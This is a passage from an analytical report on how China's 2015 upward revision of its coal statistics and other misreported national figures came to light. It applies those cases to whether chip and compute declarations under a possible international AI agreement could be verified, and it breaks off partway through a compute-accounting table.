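The 17% and 14% figures differ because the first measures coal by weight and the second by energy content. Lower-quality coal has more ash and gives less heat per tonne. Dialogue Earth's *China's coal consumption and CO2 emissions* (2016) puts the increase for 2013 at 16% by weight, while *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions*, by Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew, puts it at 13.6% by energy. Either the added coal held about 15% less energy per tonne than the coal already in the statistics, or China's statistics bureau lowered its estimate of the energy per tonne for all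 coal.

Consumption rose more than production because the old figures didn't balance. The coal a country uses should roughly equal its production plus net imports, minus any additions to its stockpiles, a total known as apparent consumption. For 2012, this was 274 million tonnes, or 7.8%, more than the consumption China had reported, and the revision closed most of the gap. So almost half of the added 600 million tonnes was probably coal that the bureau had already counted when it left a mine or entered a port, but not when it was burned. The remaining 330 million tonnes or so had been missing from both the supply and consumption figures.

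### Coal that nobody counted

Large companies in China report their energy use throughout the year. The bureau surveys a sample of smaller companies and estimates the rest, partly by extrapolating from the large ones. Every five years it holds a census that is meant to cover every company. The third census collected data for 2013 and led to the 2015 revision. It didn't cover earlier years, so the bureau estimated the new figures for 2000 to 2012 by extrapolation, including the 600 million tonnes it added for 2012.

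The first two censuses had also raised the figures. Zheng, Shan and colleagues calculate in *How modifications of China's energy data affect carbon mitigation targets* that the 2006 revision raised reported total energy use by an average of 5% for 1999 to 2003, and the 2010 revision raised it by 7% for 2000 to 2007. The surveys also seem to become less accurate as time passes after a census. In Zheng and colleagues' data, the 2015 revision added 5.7% to reported energy use for 2008, a census year, and 10.9% for 2012.

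In the late 1990s the government ordered many small mines to close, but many stopped reporting their output instead, as Buckley describes. Small firms still produced 31% of China's coal in 2009, and most had no energy records or no staff qualified to report them, according to *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2012). Small users were also hard to track. Song Guojun, an environmental economist at Renmin University, said in AFP's *China raises coal use figures by billions of tonnes* (2015) that many sources of coal use in counties and even cities had never entered the official statistics.

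The pattern of the corrections fits this explanation. Mathews and Tan attribute almost a quarter of the coal added for 2012 to mining and washing coal, 14% to basic chemicals, and 13% to cement and similar products. They attribute only 11% to power generation, although power stations account for about 45% of China's coal use. Power stations are mostly large, and their output is easy to measure. The revision also changed the figures for oil by only 0 to 1.7% and those for natural gas by only 0.7 to 3.4%, probably because a few large companies supply most of both.

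### The provinces' higher total

China publishes energy statistics for each province and for the whole country, and the provincial figures should add up to the national total. Guan and colleagues found that for 2010 the provinces had reported 3,910 million tonnes of raw coal, 747 million more than the national figure. Across all fuels, the gap was equivalent to 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2), about as much as Japan emitted in a year.

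The bureau said its figures differed from the provinces' because they used different factors to convert fuels into a standard unit of energy. Guan and colleagues pointed out that the number of tonnes should still have matched, but it didn't. Officials also blamed double counting, since a company with sites in two provinces might report the same coal in both. The gap was 747 million tonnes, so double counting probably explains only part of it.

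By 2012 the gap between the national figure and the provinces' total had reached about 800 million tonnes. The revision closed about three quarters of that gap by adding 600 million tonnes to the national figure. For 2013 the two nearly agreed. The provinces' figures therefore seem to have been closer to the truth, though they also had problems. *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2015) reports that the amount of coal that provinces recorded sending to one another in 2012 differed by 370 million tonnes from the amount they recorded receiving.

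### Concealment or poor data?

Officials did have reasons to distort the figures. Guan and colleagues note that China's statistics offices aren't independent and that other parts of government press them for convenient numbers. Local leaders' careers depended on economic growth, so they had a reason to overstate output and the energy used to produce it. The central government had promised to cut energy use per unit of GDP by 20% between 2006 and 2010, so it benefited from a low national total. These incentives would produce the gap Guan and colleagues found between high provincial figures and a low national one.

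The government gave no reason for the size of the revision, and the energy and statistics agencies didn't answer Buckley's questions. Korsbakken and colleagues found that the censuses had revised coal consumption almost exclusively upwards, whereas random errors should produce revisions in both directions. Dialogue Earth adds that outsiders can't tell whether the figures agree better now because the data improved or because the bureau adjusted its methods until they matched.

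Mathews and Tan argue against concealment because they found that the old figures had also understated energy from non-fossil sources such as hydropower, nuclear and wind, by 15 to 22%. A government that wanted to look green would have had little reason to hide its clean energy. This is a good argument against that motive, but an official who wanted to meet a target for total energy use per unit of GDP would have gained by leaving out energy of every kind.

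What China published is better evidence that the undercount wasn't deliberate. Anyone could add up the provincial figures or compare coal supplied with coal used, and both calculations showed that the national figure was too low. Almost half of the missing 600 million tonnes still appeared in the production and import figures, where someone hiding it would probably have removed it. The bureau then published the correction itself, in the year of the Paris negotiations. The corrections were large for industries with many small firms and small for oil, gas and power. This also suggests that the surveys missed companies, because an official suppressing the total would have had no obvious reason to report power stations' use more accurately.

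The next revision also supports this. It raised China's emissions for 2014 to 2017 by an average of only 0.3%, according to *Assessment to China's Recent Emission Pattern Shifts* (Guan, 2021). If the bureau had been deliberately holding the total down and correcting it at each census, another large increase would have been likely.

Poor data collection therefore best explains most of the missing coal. Political incentives may still have mattered, because a bureau has less reason to fix errors quickly when they make the government look good.

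### What outsiders already knew

In 2011 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, warned that weaknesses in China's statistical system made it hard to assess progress towards its emissions goals. A year later Guan and colleagues estimated the size of the discrepancy. Zhou Fengqi, an adviser to an American environmental group, told AFP that "we always felt there was a gap" between the coal association's statistics and the bureau's.

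The consultancy Wood Mackenzie wrote that the revised figures were close to its own view of actual demand. It made this comparison after the revision, and its public summary gives no tonnages, so this is only weak evidence that the firm knew the right number beforehand.

Liu and colleagues provide a better test, because they published their estimate before the November headlines and explained how they made it. They calculated apparent consumption from production and trade data, which they considered more reliable than the reported consumption figures. Their total for 2013 was 3.84 billion tonnes. The old official figure was about 3.66 billion and the revised one 4.24 billion, so their estimate was also higher than the old figure, but by less than a third of the official increase.

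They fell short because the production figures were also too low. Liu and colleagues had trusted those figures partly because government-owned companies, which kept good records, mined 97% of the coal. But the revision raised production by up to 7%. Comparing supply with use reveals missing coal only if it is missing from just one side of the accounts.

### Why emissions rose by less

Korsbakken and colleagues estimate that the revision raised China's CO2 emissions from fossil fuels in 2013 by 925 million tonnes, or 11.2%. This is less than the 16% increase in coal by weight, partly because the carbon in coal follows its energy content more closely than its weight, and coal measured by energy content rose by 13.6%. In addition, about a fifth of China's emissions came from other sources, mostly oil and gas, whose figures hardly changed. The International Energy Agency gave a lower estimate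 of 4 to 6% for 2011 and 2012. Korsbakken and colleagues caution that the revision affects each emissions database differently because the databases use different methods.

Meanwhile, Liu and colleagues argued in *Nature* that other researchers had overestimated China's emissions. Their reason was that Chinese coal contains less carbon than the usual factor assumes. The carbon released by a tonne of coal is

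energy per tonne × carbon per unit of energy × share of the carbon that burns

They tested 602 samples from China's 100 largest coal-mining areas. The carbon per unit of energy was within 2% of the default value from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the energy per tonne was much lower, because the coal was about 27% ash. The two calculations are:

- **IPCC default:** 28.2 GJ per tonne × 25.8 kg of carbon per GJ × 98% = 0.713 tonnes of carbon per tonne of coal.
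- **Chinese samples:** 20.6 × 26.32 × 92% = 0.499 tonnes.

The measured factor is 30% lower than the default. The paper's abstract gives the difference as 40%, which is closer to how much higher the default is than the measured factor.

Teng and Zhu (2015), in *Which estimation is more accurate?*, objected that 0.713 was the wrong starting point. The IPCC lists separate defaults for five types of coal, from 0.322 to 0.713, and Liu and colleagues had compared an average of all Chinese coal with the highest, which is for coking coal. China's own emissions inventory for 2005 worked out at 0.533. Teng and Zhu weren't neutral, since one of them worked at an institute of the state planning agency, which was in charge of that inventory. But they are right about the IPCC's list, which anyone can look up.

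The two corrections together raise or lower the estimate, depending on the starting point. The table shows the old and new coal totals for 2012 multiplied by each factor, and then by 44/12 to convert carbon into CO2. It covers only coal and assumes all of it was burned.

| Carbon per tonne of coal | CO2 from 3.5 billion tonnes (old total) | CO2 from 4.1 billion tonnes (new total) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.713 (IPCC, coking coal) | 9.2 billion tonnes | 10.7 billion tonnes |
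| 0.533 (China's 2005 inventory) | 6.8 billion tonnes | 8.0 billion tonnes |
| 0.499 (Liu and colleagues) | 6.4 billion tonnes | 7.5 billion tonnes |

An estimate of China's emissions from coal that used the coking coal factor would have to fall by 18%, from 9.2 to 7.5 billion tonnes, even though China burned more coal than anyone had reported. An estimate that used the factor from China's inventory would have to rise by 10%, from 6.8 to 7.5 billion tonnes. China's inventory is the fairer starting point, so the two corrections together probably raised the best estimate.

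The revision also weakened the main finding in *Nature*. Liu and colleagues put China's total emissions for 2013 at 2.49 billion tonnes of carbon, compared with 2.84 billion in EDGAR, a European database. The revised coal total would raise their figure to about 2.69 billion and shrink the gap with EDGAR from 12% to about 5%. In November 2015, Climate College's *Chinese CO2 emissions may be uncertain but existing estimates are still valid* similarly found that, with the revised coal figures and an emission factor of 0.5, China's emissions fell in the middle of the range that international databases had already published. Some of those databases may have been roughly right because they counted too little coal but assumed too much carbon per tonne.

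### Did the revision make China's targets easier to meet?

A government might welcome a higher base, because later cuts then look larger. Whether the 2015 revision helped depends on the type of target.

China had promised to cut its carbon intensity, the CO2 it emits per unit of GDP, by 40 to 45% between 2005 and 2020. The revision made this target harder to meet because it raised energy figures for later years by a larger percentage than the 2005 figure. In Zheng and colleagues' data, it added 3.6% to total energy use for 2005 and 10.9% for 2012. If the old figures had shown a 25% fall in energy use per unit of GDP over that period, the new ones would show a fall of only 20%, assuming the GDP figures stayed the same. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the revision made the carbon targets about 5% harder to meet and might delay meeting them by two years.

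China also had a 4.2-billion-tonne limit on its coal use for 2020. Under the old figures, it could have burned about 15% more coal than in 2013 and stayed within the limit, but the new figures put it already over.

Wood Mackenzie judged that the revision would make one goal in particular easier to achieve, China's pledge to stop its emissions growing by around 2030. China hadn't said how high the peak would be, so a higher starting point did it no harm. But officials who wanted to flatter their record would have raised the 2005 figure the most, and the bureau raised it much less than the later ones. The old, incomplete figures had made China's record look better than the revised ones did.

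A later change of definition helped China far more than the coal revision did. China aimed to cut its carbon intensity by 18% between 2020 and 2025. Its annual reports added up to a cut of 12.4%, but in March 2026 the new five-year plan put the cut at 17.7%. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, traces the difference to an unannounced change in what the measure covers. It now seems to include emissions from industrial processes such as cement-making, which had fallen, and to exclude fossil fuels used as raw materials for chemicals, which had grown quickly. A 12.4% cut implies that emissions grew by about 1,430 million tonnes, compared with 690 million for a 17.7% cut. Myllyvirta could attribute only about half of this difference to the new coverage, leaving some 380 million tonnes unexplained.

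The change also affects the next target. LSE, the London university, calculated that under the old definition China would have needed a 23% cut between 2026 and 2030 to stay on course for its 2030 pledge. China set a target of 17% under the new definition. According to a reply published by Dialogue Earth, the change doesn't make the 2030 pledge itself easier, because other countries will assess it from China's full emissions inventory. Estimates derived from carbon intensity are also uncertain, according to the reply, partly because China revises its GDP. Both points are fair, but neither explains the missing 380 million tonnes.

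### How far does the case apply to AI chips?

China's computing total could have the same weakness as its coal total, because the official count can leave out small data centres. Outsiders could try Guan and colleagues' test by adding up the provinces' computing totals, if every province counts the same chips at the same precision.

The supply of chips is easier to track than the supply of coal. China had thousands of coal mines, but Huawei makes most of the country's own AI chips, and Nvidia designed most of the ones it imported. In this respect chips are more like oil and gas, whose figures hardly changed in 2015. The exception is smuggled chips, which can be missing from both the supply figures and the users' returns, like coal from a mine that was supposed to have closed. Comparing the two sets of figures wouldn't reveal them in that case.

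A count of chips also has to allow for their age. Coal burns once, so a mistake in the 2005 figure doesn't affect the amount burned in 2012, but chips accumulate, and an outsider has to guess when their owners stop using them. A country that buys 400,000 H100e every year has 2 million in use if chips last five years, but 1.2 million if they last three. The guess matters less while purchases are growing fast. If they double every year, assuming five years gives a total only 11% higher than assuming three.

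A census of AI chips every five years would be of little use because chips become obsolete so quickly. China's official AI computing total almost tripled between March 2025 and June 2026. The coal revision came two years after the year its census covered, and after the same delay a chip census would describe only a fraction of the stock. One advantage of chips over coal is that an inspector can still find and count them years after purchase.

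Converting chips into computing power is more prone to error than converting coal into carbon. The highest and lowest coal-to-carbon factors in the table above differ by 43%, whereas an A100's listed speed can vary 16-fold depending on the numerical precision.

Chips also leave fewer physical traces than coal. Burning coal releases nitrogen oxides, which satellites can measure, and Liu and colleagues found that the satellite data fitted their higher estimate of growth in energy use better than the official one. Chips emit no pollutants themselves. They use electricity and give off heat, but a power station's emissions don't show which of its customers run AI chips, and an idle chip uses little power. Even for coal, though, physical measurements can miss large errors. Direct measurements of the total CO2 in the air didn't reveal China's missing 925 million tonnes, because they can't easily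 separate one country's emissions from everyone else's or from what forests and oceans absorb.

Analysts can also check reported coal use against the output of the industries that burn coal. Official data showed coal demand rising by 3.3% in 2022, but Myllyvirta (2023) pointed out in *Contradictory coal data clouds China's CO2 emissions 'rebound' in 2022* that coal power had grown by only 0.7%, while steel output had fallen by 2% and cement output by 11%. The demand-side estimate of China's chips works in a similar way, but AI developers publish much less about their activity than steel and cement makers do about their output.

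Outsiders could still rely on the trend in China's coal figures. Korsbakken and colleagues found that the censuses typically changed a year's growth rate by only about one percentage point, even when they changed the level by 10% or more, because the surveys missed a fairly steady share of the coal. But the coverage of China's computing total probably widened in late 2025, so its growth rate may be less reliable than its level.

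An error of 17%, as in the coal figures, would also be too small for the outside counts of China's chips to detect.

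## How were other misreported national figures found out?

Outsiders found several misreported figures by comparing them with measurements the government didn't control, such as light seen from space or gas in the air. The biggest corrections to Greece's deficit came after elections, when a new government examined its predecessor's accounts. The size of an error is little evidence of whether anyone lied, since one of the largest revisions, to Nigeria's GDP, came from better methods.

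| Figure | Reason to misreport | How the error came to light | Delay | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece's deficit for 2008 | A limit of 3% of GDP | Questions from the EU's statistics office and a change of government | 6 months | 5.0% of GDP reported, later 7.7% |
| China's fish catch | Local officials' promotion depended on output | A model of what each part of the sea should yield | Up to 13 years | Reported catch almost twice the estimate |
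| GDP growth in autocracies | Credit for a growing economy | Night-time light measured by satellites | Unknown | Growth overstated by about 35% on average |
| CFC-11, a banned gas | Production was illegal after 2010 | Air samples from Korea and Japan | About 6 years | About 7,000 extra tonnes a year |
| Nigeria's GDP | None needed | A new base year and a much longer list of businesses | Up to 24 years | Raised by 89% for 2013 |

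### Greece's budget deficit

In 2004, a government audit and questions from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, exposed the first round of misreporting in Greece's deficit figures. A deficit is the amount by which a government spends more than it collects. EU countries report theirs to Eurostat, and the limit of 3% of GDP gives a country just above it a reason to underreport. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) shows how much Greece revised its figures in 2004.

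| Year | Deficit reported in March 2004 (% of GDP) | Deficit reported in September 2004 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 2001 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

All four deficits were under the limit in March and over it in September. The largest correction for the first three years was for unrecorded military spending, which came to 1.9% of GDP in 2000.

The better-known scandal began in 2009. Four successive figures for that year's deficit ran from 3.7% of GDP to 15.4%:

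- **Spring 2009:** 3.7%, the Greek government's forecast.
- **October 2009:** 12.5%, a new forecast after a change of government.
- **April 2010:** 13.6%, the first figure for the completed year. ForexLive (2010) reported that Eurostat expected to revise it by another 0.3 to 0.5 points.
- **November 2010:** 15.4%, according to investingLive, so the revision was 1.8 points.

Not all of the rise from 3.7 to 15.4% was misreporting. The first two figures were forecasts, which Eurostat doesn't check, and the European Commission attributed the jump between them partly to the economic crisis and to overspending in an election year.

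The deficit for 2008 is a better test, because the year was over before Greece reported anything. Greece first reported 4.8%, then raised that to 5.0% in April 2009 after questions from Eurostat. Eurostat asked about hospital debts that month, and the Greek authorities replied with official health ministry documents certifying the amounts. Eurostat then approved the 5.0%. Greece reported 5.6% on 2 October and 7.7% on 21 October. The Commission found that the statistics office had recorded smaller hospital debts than its own survey of hospitals showed. The accounting office, part of the finance ministry, had supplied wrong data on interest and other items.

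Politics may also have influenced the correction. About half of the increase between the two October reports was €2.5 billion of hospital debt, which the finance ministry told the statisticians to record under 2008 without giving any evidence that it belonged in that year. A new government benefits if old debts are recorded in its predecessor's accounts. That month, the head of the statistics office repeatedly complained to Eurostat about political interference. He said he received figures that implied a deficit of 6.7%, was then told to wait until the accounting office had met the minister, and was finally ordered to send the new report regardless of his objections.

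Greece had received more scrutiny than any other member state. Eurostat had made ten visits since 2004 and had published five formal reservations about the data. But its rules relied on governments to cooperate in good faith and made no provision for deliberate misreporting. Its staff could question the statisticians but couldn't audit the ministries that supplied the numbers. They could still check the numbers against separate financial accounts, because a government that overspends has to borrow or run down its assets, and those accounts record both. In October 2009 Eurostat asked Greece to explain a discrepancy between the two.

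In January 2010 the Commission said it would seek audit powers for Eurostat, EUobserver reported. Eurostat had them by November and used them for the 15.4% figure, according to Agence Europe's *First “reliable” Greek statistics in five years* (2010). Euro2day's *Eurostat* reported in October 2026 that Eurostat has accepted Greece's data without reservation since then.

### The statistician's trial

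Andreas Georgiou, who sent Eurostat the 15.4% figure, became head of ELSTAT, Greece's new statistics authority, in 2010. He spent the next 15 years defending himself. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in September 2011, according to Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of ‘Violation of Duty’ Case*. One accusation was that he had inflated the deficit figure, which some politicians believed had pushed Greece deeper into austerity. Xafa (2025), in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*, counts three acquittals on that charge, the last in 2019.

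The other accusation was that he hadn't let ELSTAT's board vote on the figures before he sent them. Three judges unanimously acquitted him in December 2016, but he was convicted at a second trial in 2017, and the supreme court upheld the conviction in June 2018, according to the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021). He received a two-year suspended sentence. The International Statistical Institute (ISI, 2025) argued that he had followed the European code for statisticians, which protects their professional independence. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that his trial had been unfair, and Greece's supreme court annulled the conviction in September 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026).

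A model in which a state weighs duties against fines leaves out the personal risk that Georgiou took. A statistician who finds unlisted chips in a national total might reasonably keep quiet to avoid that risk.

### China's fish catch

Local officials in China had the opposite incentive, because their promotion could depend on producing more. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compiles the only global fishing statistics, and it has to use the numbers member countries send even when they look doubtful. Watson and Pauly (2001), in *Systematic distortions in world fisheries catch trends*, looked for a way to test those numbers.

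The researchers divided the ocean into about 176,000 cells, each half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude. According to Science News' *Fishy data hid decline in global catch*, they recorded conditions in each cell, such as depth, surface temperature and plant growth at the bottom of the food chain. They then worked out how strongly each condition affected catches and used the resulting equation to predict the catch in every cell. The predictions were reasonable for most of the world but consistently lower than reported catches near China's coast. For 1999, the estimated catch in China's waters was barely half of what China had reported.

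Correcting the error reversed the trend in the global catch. Official figures showed a gradual increase, but the corrected figures had been falling since 1988, according to The Irish Times' *Something fishy about the figures*. Down To Earth's *Fishy depictions* reported that China's waters cover about 1% of the ocean's surface but accounted for 40% of the gap between reported and corrected catches. Governments had therefore been basing fishing policy for over a decade on a trend that may have been the opposite of the real one.

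The model shows a gap but not its cause. The evidence for over-reporting comes from a background report by Pang, Pauly and Watson, which examines how China collected its statistics and what local fisheries officials stood to gain. Other food-producing sectors had similar problems. The central government had also announced a policy of zero growth in catches, partly to stop local officials from exaggerating. That policy removes the reward for reporting a larger catch each year, but officials can just as easily invent a flat figure.

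Other factors may explain at least part of the gap. Intensive fishing can remove large predators and leave more of the small fish they used to eat, so a heavily fished sea can yield a bigger total catch than its depth and temperature would suggest. Chinese boats may also have caught some of the fish in other countries' waters and recorded them as domestic. China's distant-water fleet is hard to study, so Pauly, Belhabib and colleagues, in *China's distant‐water fisheries in the 21st century*, had to estimate its catch for 2000 to 2011 from reports of where Chinese vessels had appeared and from the usual catch of each type of vessel.

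Watson and Pauly built their equation from reported catches, so their method can only detect countries that exaggerate more than others do. If every country had overstated its catch by 20%, the predictions would also have been 20% too high, and comparing them with the reported catches would not have revealed the exaggeration.

I find the case for a large overstatement convincing, since the model and the incentives both support it. But "half" is much less certain than Greece's 7.7%, because nobody can now weigh the fish that were caught.

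### Economic growth and night lights

Richer places generally use more light at night, and satellites can measure that light without relying on government reports. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) used these measurements to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth.

The test doesn't assume that light measures GDP accurately. It compares how much reported GDP rises, on average, when light increases by a given amount, which economists call an elasticity. Suppose that in democracies a 10% increase in light goes with a 3% increase in reported GDP. If the same increase in light goes with 4.05% in autocracies, their reported growth is 35% higher than the light would suggest. (The two growth rates are invented, but Martinez's estimate of the overstatement is about 35%.)

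An overstatement of that size compounds. A country whose economy grew by 5% a year would report 6.75%. After 20 years, the economy would be 2.65 times its original size, but the country would report 3.69 times, overstating the economy's size by 39%.

Martinez checked whether differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification or the quality of the statistics office explained the gap, and found that none did. Economic structure could matter because some autocracies rely on mining or heavy industry, which might add a lot to GDP but little to light.

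A subtler objection is that errors in the light data could skew the comparison between democracies and autocracies. *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space*, a World Bank paper, notes that these errors vary between countries and that satellite sensors occasionally need recalibrating. Random errors make the link between light and GDP look weaker than it is. If the data were noisier for democracies, a given increase in light would seem to go with less growth there, and autocracies would look as if they were overstating theirs. The paper also found that the link varies slightly with a country's income and economic structure.

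The timing of the gap is harder to attribute to errors in satellite data. In an earlier version of the paper, Martinez found that the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country became too rich to qualify for foreign aid. A government that wants aid has a reason to look poor until it no longer qualifies, but there is no reason to expect satellite errors to change at the same moment.

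Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that autocracies exaggerate GDP through public investment and government consumption, and avoid inflating figures that others can check, such as international trade. If governments treat computing power the same way, a false total is more likely to involve chips made and installed in the country than imported chips, which the seller also records.

None of this evidence shows that a particular country's figure is false. The 35% is an average across many governments, some of which may report honestly. Dividing China's growth rate by 1.35 would misuse that average, and applying the same correction to China's computing total would be worse.

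### A banned gas in the air

The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty to protect the ozone layer, required countries to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010. Emissions should have kept falling after that, but they began to rise around 2013.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced part of the rise to eastern China. Two monitoring stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, had recorded spikes in the gas when polluted air passed over them, and the spikes grew after 2012. The stations outside Asia recorded nothing similar. The researchers explained in Dialogue Earth that they used weather data to simulate how the air had travelled. They then found which emissions would produce the measured spikes.

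Eastern China emitted an estimated 7,000 tonnes a year more of a banned ozone-destroying chemical in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, which roughly doubled the region's emissions. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and probably resulted from new, unreported production, according to Nature Asia. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reported that the region accounted for about 40 to 60% of the global rise.

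Air samples couldn't show who had made the CFC-11. They also don't give the amount produced, because foam can hold the gas for years before releasing it. Investigators on the ground from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and the *New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*.

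A national declaration can be false without the government having lied. The factories had good reason to hide illegal production from their own authorities, who had closed some of them. The measurements don't show whether officials elsewhere had knowingly ignored it. The same uncertainty would apply if a country's companies had left smuggled chips off their census forms.

By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, below the 2008 to 2012 level of roughly 7,200 tonnes. The paper appeared only in May of that year, so the earlier reports and the factory closures probably did more than the paper to reduce emissions. The stations made it possible to check that the fall was real without relying on the Chinese government's word.

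The source of the rest of the global rise is less clear. The Conversation (2019) pointed out that the monitoring networks have gaps in regional coverage. A factory upwind of Gosan was easy to detect, but one in a region without a station might have escaped notice.

### Nigeria's GDP nearly doubled

In April 2014 Nigeria's statistics bureau raised its figure for the country's 2013 GDP by 89%, from about $270 billion to $510 billion. ODI notes that Nigeria thereby overtook South Africa as Africa's largest economy. A revision this large and this good for a country's prestige looks more suspicious than anything Greece did.

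*Measuring Better* (Kale, 2014), written by the bureau's head at the time, gives a mostly convincing explanation. Nigeria's GDP estimates still used 1990 as their base year. Statisticians use the base year's prices and industries as the reference for later years, so the total can miss even enormous growth in an industry that barely existed then. The UN's statistical commission recommends a new base year every five years, and Nigeria had waited about 20. The bureau moved the base to 2010 and expanded its list of businesses from 83,733 to 851,628. Services turned out to make up half of the economy, compared with less than a quarter under the old series.

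The old figures had also become less accurate each year. The revision added 59.5% to GDP for 2010, 69.1% for 2011, 75.6% for 2012 and 89.2% for 2013. China's coal surveys also became less accurate between censuses, though by much less.

Nigeria's government gained from the result, so its word alone wouldn't be enough. But the National Bureau of Statistics had been working on the revision since 2011 and published its methods, and the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the African Development Bank reviewed the estimates before the announcement. Other countries' experience also makes the explanation more plausible. The bureau lists similar exercises that raised GDP by 62.8% in Ghana and 66.4% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but lowered it by 10% in Botswana and 4.4% in Lesotho. Since the procedure sometimes lowers GDP, it is unlikely to be only a way to exaggerate it.

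The new series doesn't appear to have raised the growth rate. The bureau put average growth for 2011 to 2013 at 6.4% in the new series, while the old series averaged 7.0% for 2008 to 2012. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but a government trying to impress investors would probably have wanted faster growth as well as a bigger economy.

Nigeria's old GDP figure unintentionally left out about half of the economy, a much larger error than the one in Greece's deficit. Comparing it with an independent estimate would have revealed the gap, but not whether it was deliberate. A mismatch between a national computing total and an outside count could also be unintentional, so it is worth checking when the government last updated its list of data centres before suspecting concealment.

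### The false figures nobody found

These cases can't show how often governments misreport, because they include only the false figures that were discovered. Those are also unlikely to be typical, since they tend to involve large errors and quantities that leave evidence outside the government's control.

Anyone who studied only the known cases of misreporting could wrongly conclude that outside measurements nearly always expose a false figure. Suppose governments publish 200 false figures, half of them about something outsiders can measure, like a gas in the air. If outsiders discover 60% of the false figures in that half and 5% in the other, they will find 65 in total, and 60 of those, or 92%, will come from the measurable half. The remaining 135 will go undiscovered, most of them about things outsiders can't measure.

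The known delays are also misleading because they include only misreporting that was discovered. Greece revised its 2008 deficit within months, and researchers took about six years to trace the CFC-11 emissions, but a false figure that is still undiscovered after 40 years isn't counted in the average. Estimates of chip smuggling assume a detection rate that is uncertain for the same reason.

Martinez's study avoids part of the problem by looking for a pattern across all the countries with data, rather than starting from known offenders. This means it can detect exaggeration that nobody has proved. But the method needs many countries to compare and a signal like night light for each one, so it wouldn't work for national computing totals.

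A random audit could directly measure how much misreporting has gone undiscovered. If inspectors chose 20 of 200 data centres at random, examined them thoroughly and found that three had filed false returns, they could estimate that about 30 of the 200 had done so. The estimate would be rough because the sample is small, and it would miss any data centre that wasn't on the inspectors' list.

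## Could declarations under an AI treaty be verified?

Inspectors could verify only part of a country's declaration for now. They could start checking almost immediately that the listed chips exist. Checking that the list is complete, or what the chips have been computing, is much harder, and much of the technology for that is still years away.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it lists everything it should. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the listed sites, but the list doesn't help them find what it omits.

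Inspectors can confirm everything a country declares and still miss what it leaves out, as happened in Iraq. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked its declared nuclear material and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the power to search the whole country, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the agency had been visiting for years, in buildings that its inspections didn't cover.

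The IAEA then began to look for activities that states had not declared. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that supplements existing ones. States that accept it must also report related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places and take samples that may contain traces of undeclared work. The agency also compares declarations with trade records and satellite images.

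Syria shows how long an incomplete declaration can stay in dispute. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The treaty's inspectorate, the OPCW, confirmed in early 2016 that all of it had been destroyed. But its staff kept finding gaps in the declaration, which Syria had amended 17 times by 2021. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators blamed the government. About 20 of the inspectors' questions were still open when the government fell in December 2024.

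Amending a declaration doesn't by itself prove that a government lied, but volunteering the correction is a better sign than waiting for inspectors to ask.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same two tests to AI. Companies would declare their large computing clusters and what they used them for. To test correctness, inspectors would check that the declared work took place. To test completeness, they would check that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work and that no undeclared clusters exist. A violator would choose the violation least likely to be caught. If a treaty body spots 95% of false reports about declared clusters but finds only 30% of hidden clusters, it can't count on catching more than about 30% of violators.

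### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting tests whether a declared cluster also did undeclared work. Inspectors measure how many hours the chips were running, for example with electricity meters, and calculate how many of those hours the declared work needed:

Chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Baker and colleagues deliberately assume high utilisation. If inspectors underestimated how efficiently the chips ran, they would overestimate the hours needed for the declared work, leaving time that could be used for undeclared work.

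The drawback is that honest developers look suspicious. Suppose DeepSeek had truthfully declared V3's pre-training to a treaty body, as 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2.66 million chip-hours. With the peak speed that Epoch AI assumed for the H800, 5.4 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, and a utilisation of 40%, the inspectors would calculate:

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (5.4 × 10^18 × 0.40) ≈ 1.5 million chip-hours

The other 1.1 million hours, 43% of the total, would be unexplained. At the same assumed efficiency, they could supply another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, three quarters of the compute needed to train a second V3.

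The result also depends on conventions that negotiators would have to settle first. In the table, utilisation stays at 40%, while the peak speed and the way of counting operations change.

| Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Operations counted per token | Chip-hours explained | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,979 (8-bit) | 222 billion | 1.15 million | 57% |
| 1,500 (8-bit, slower H800) | 222 billion | 1.52 million | 43% |
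| 989 (16-bit) | 222 billion | 2.31 million | 13% |
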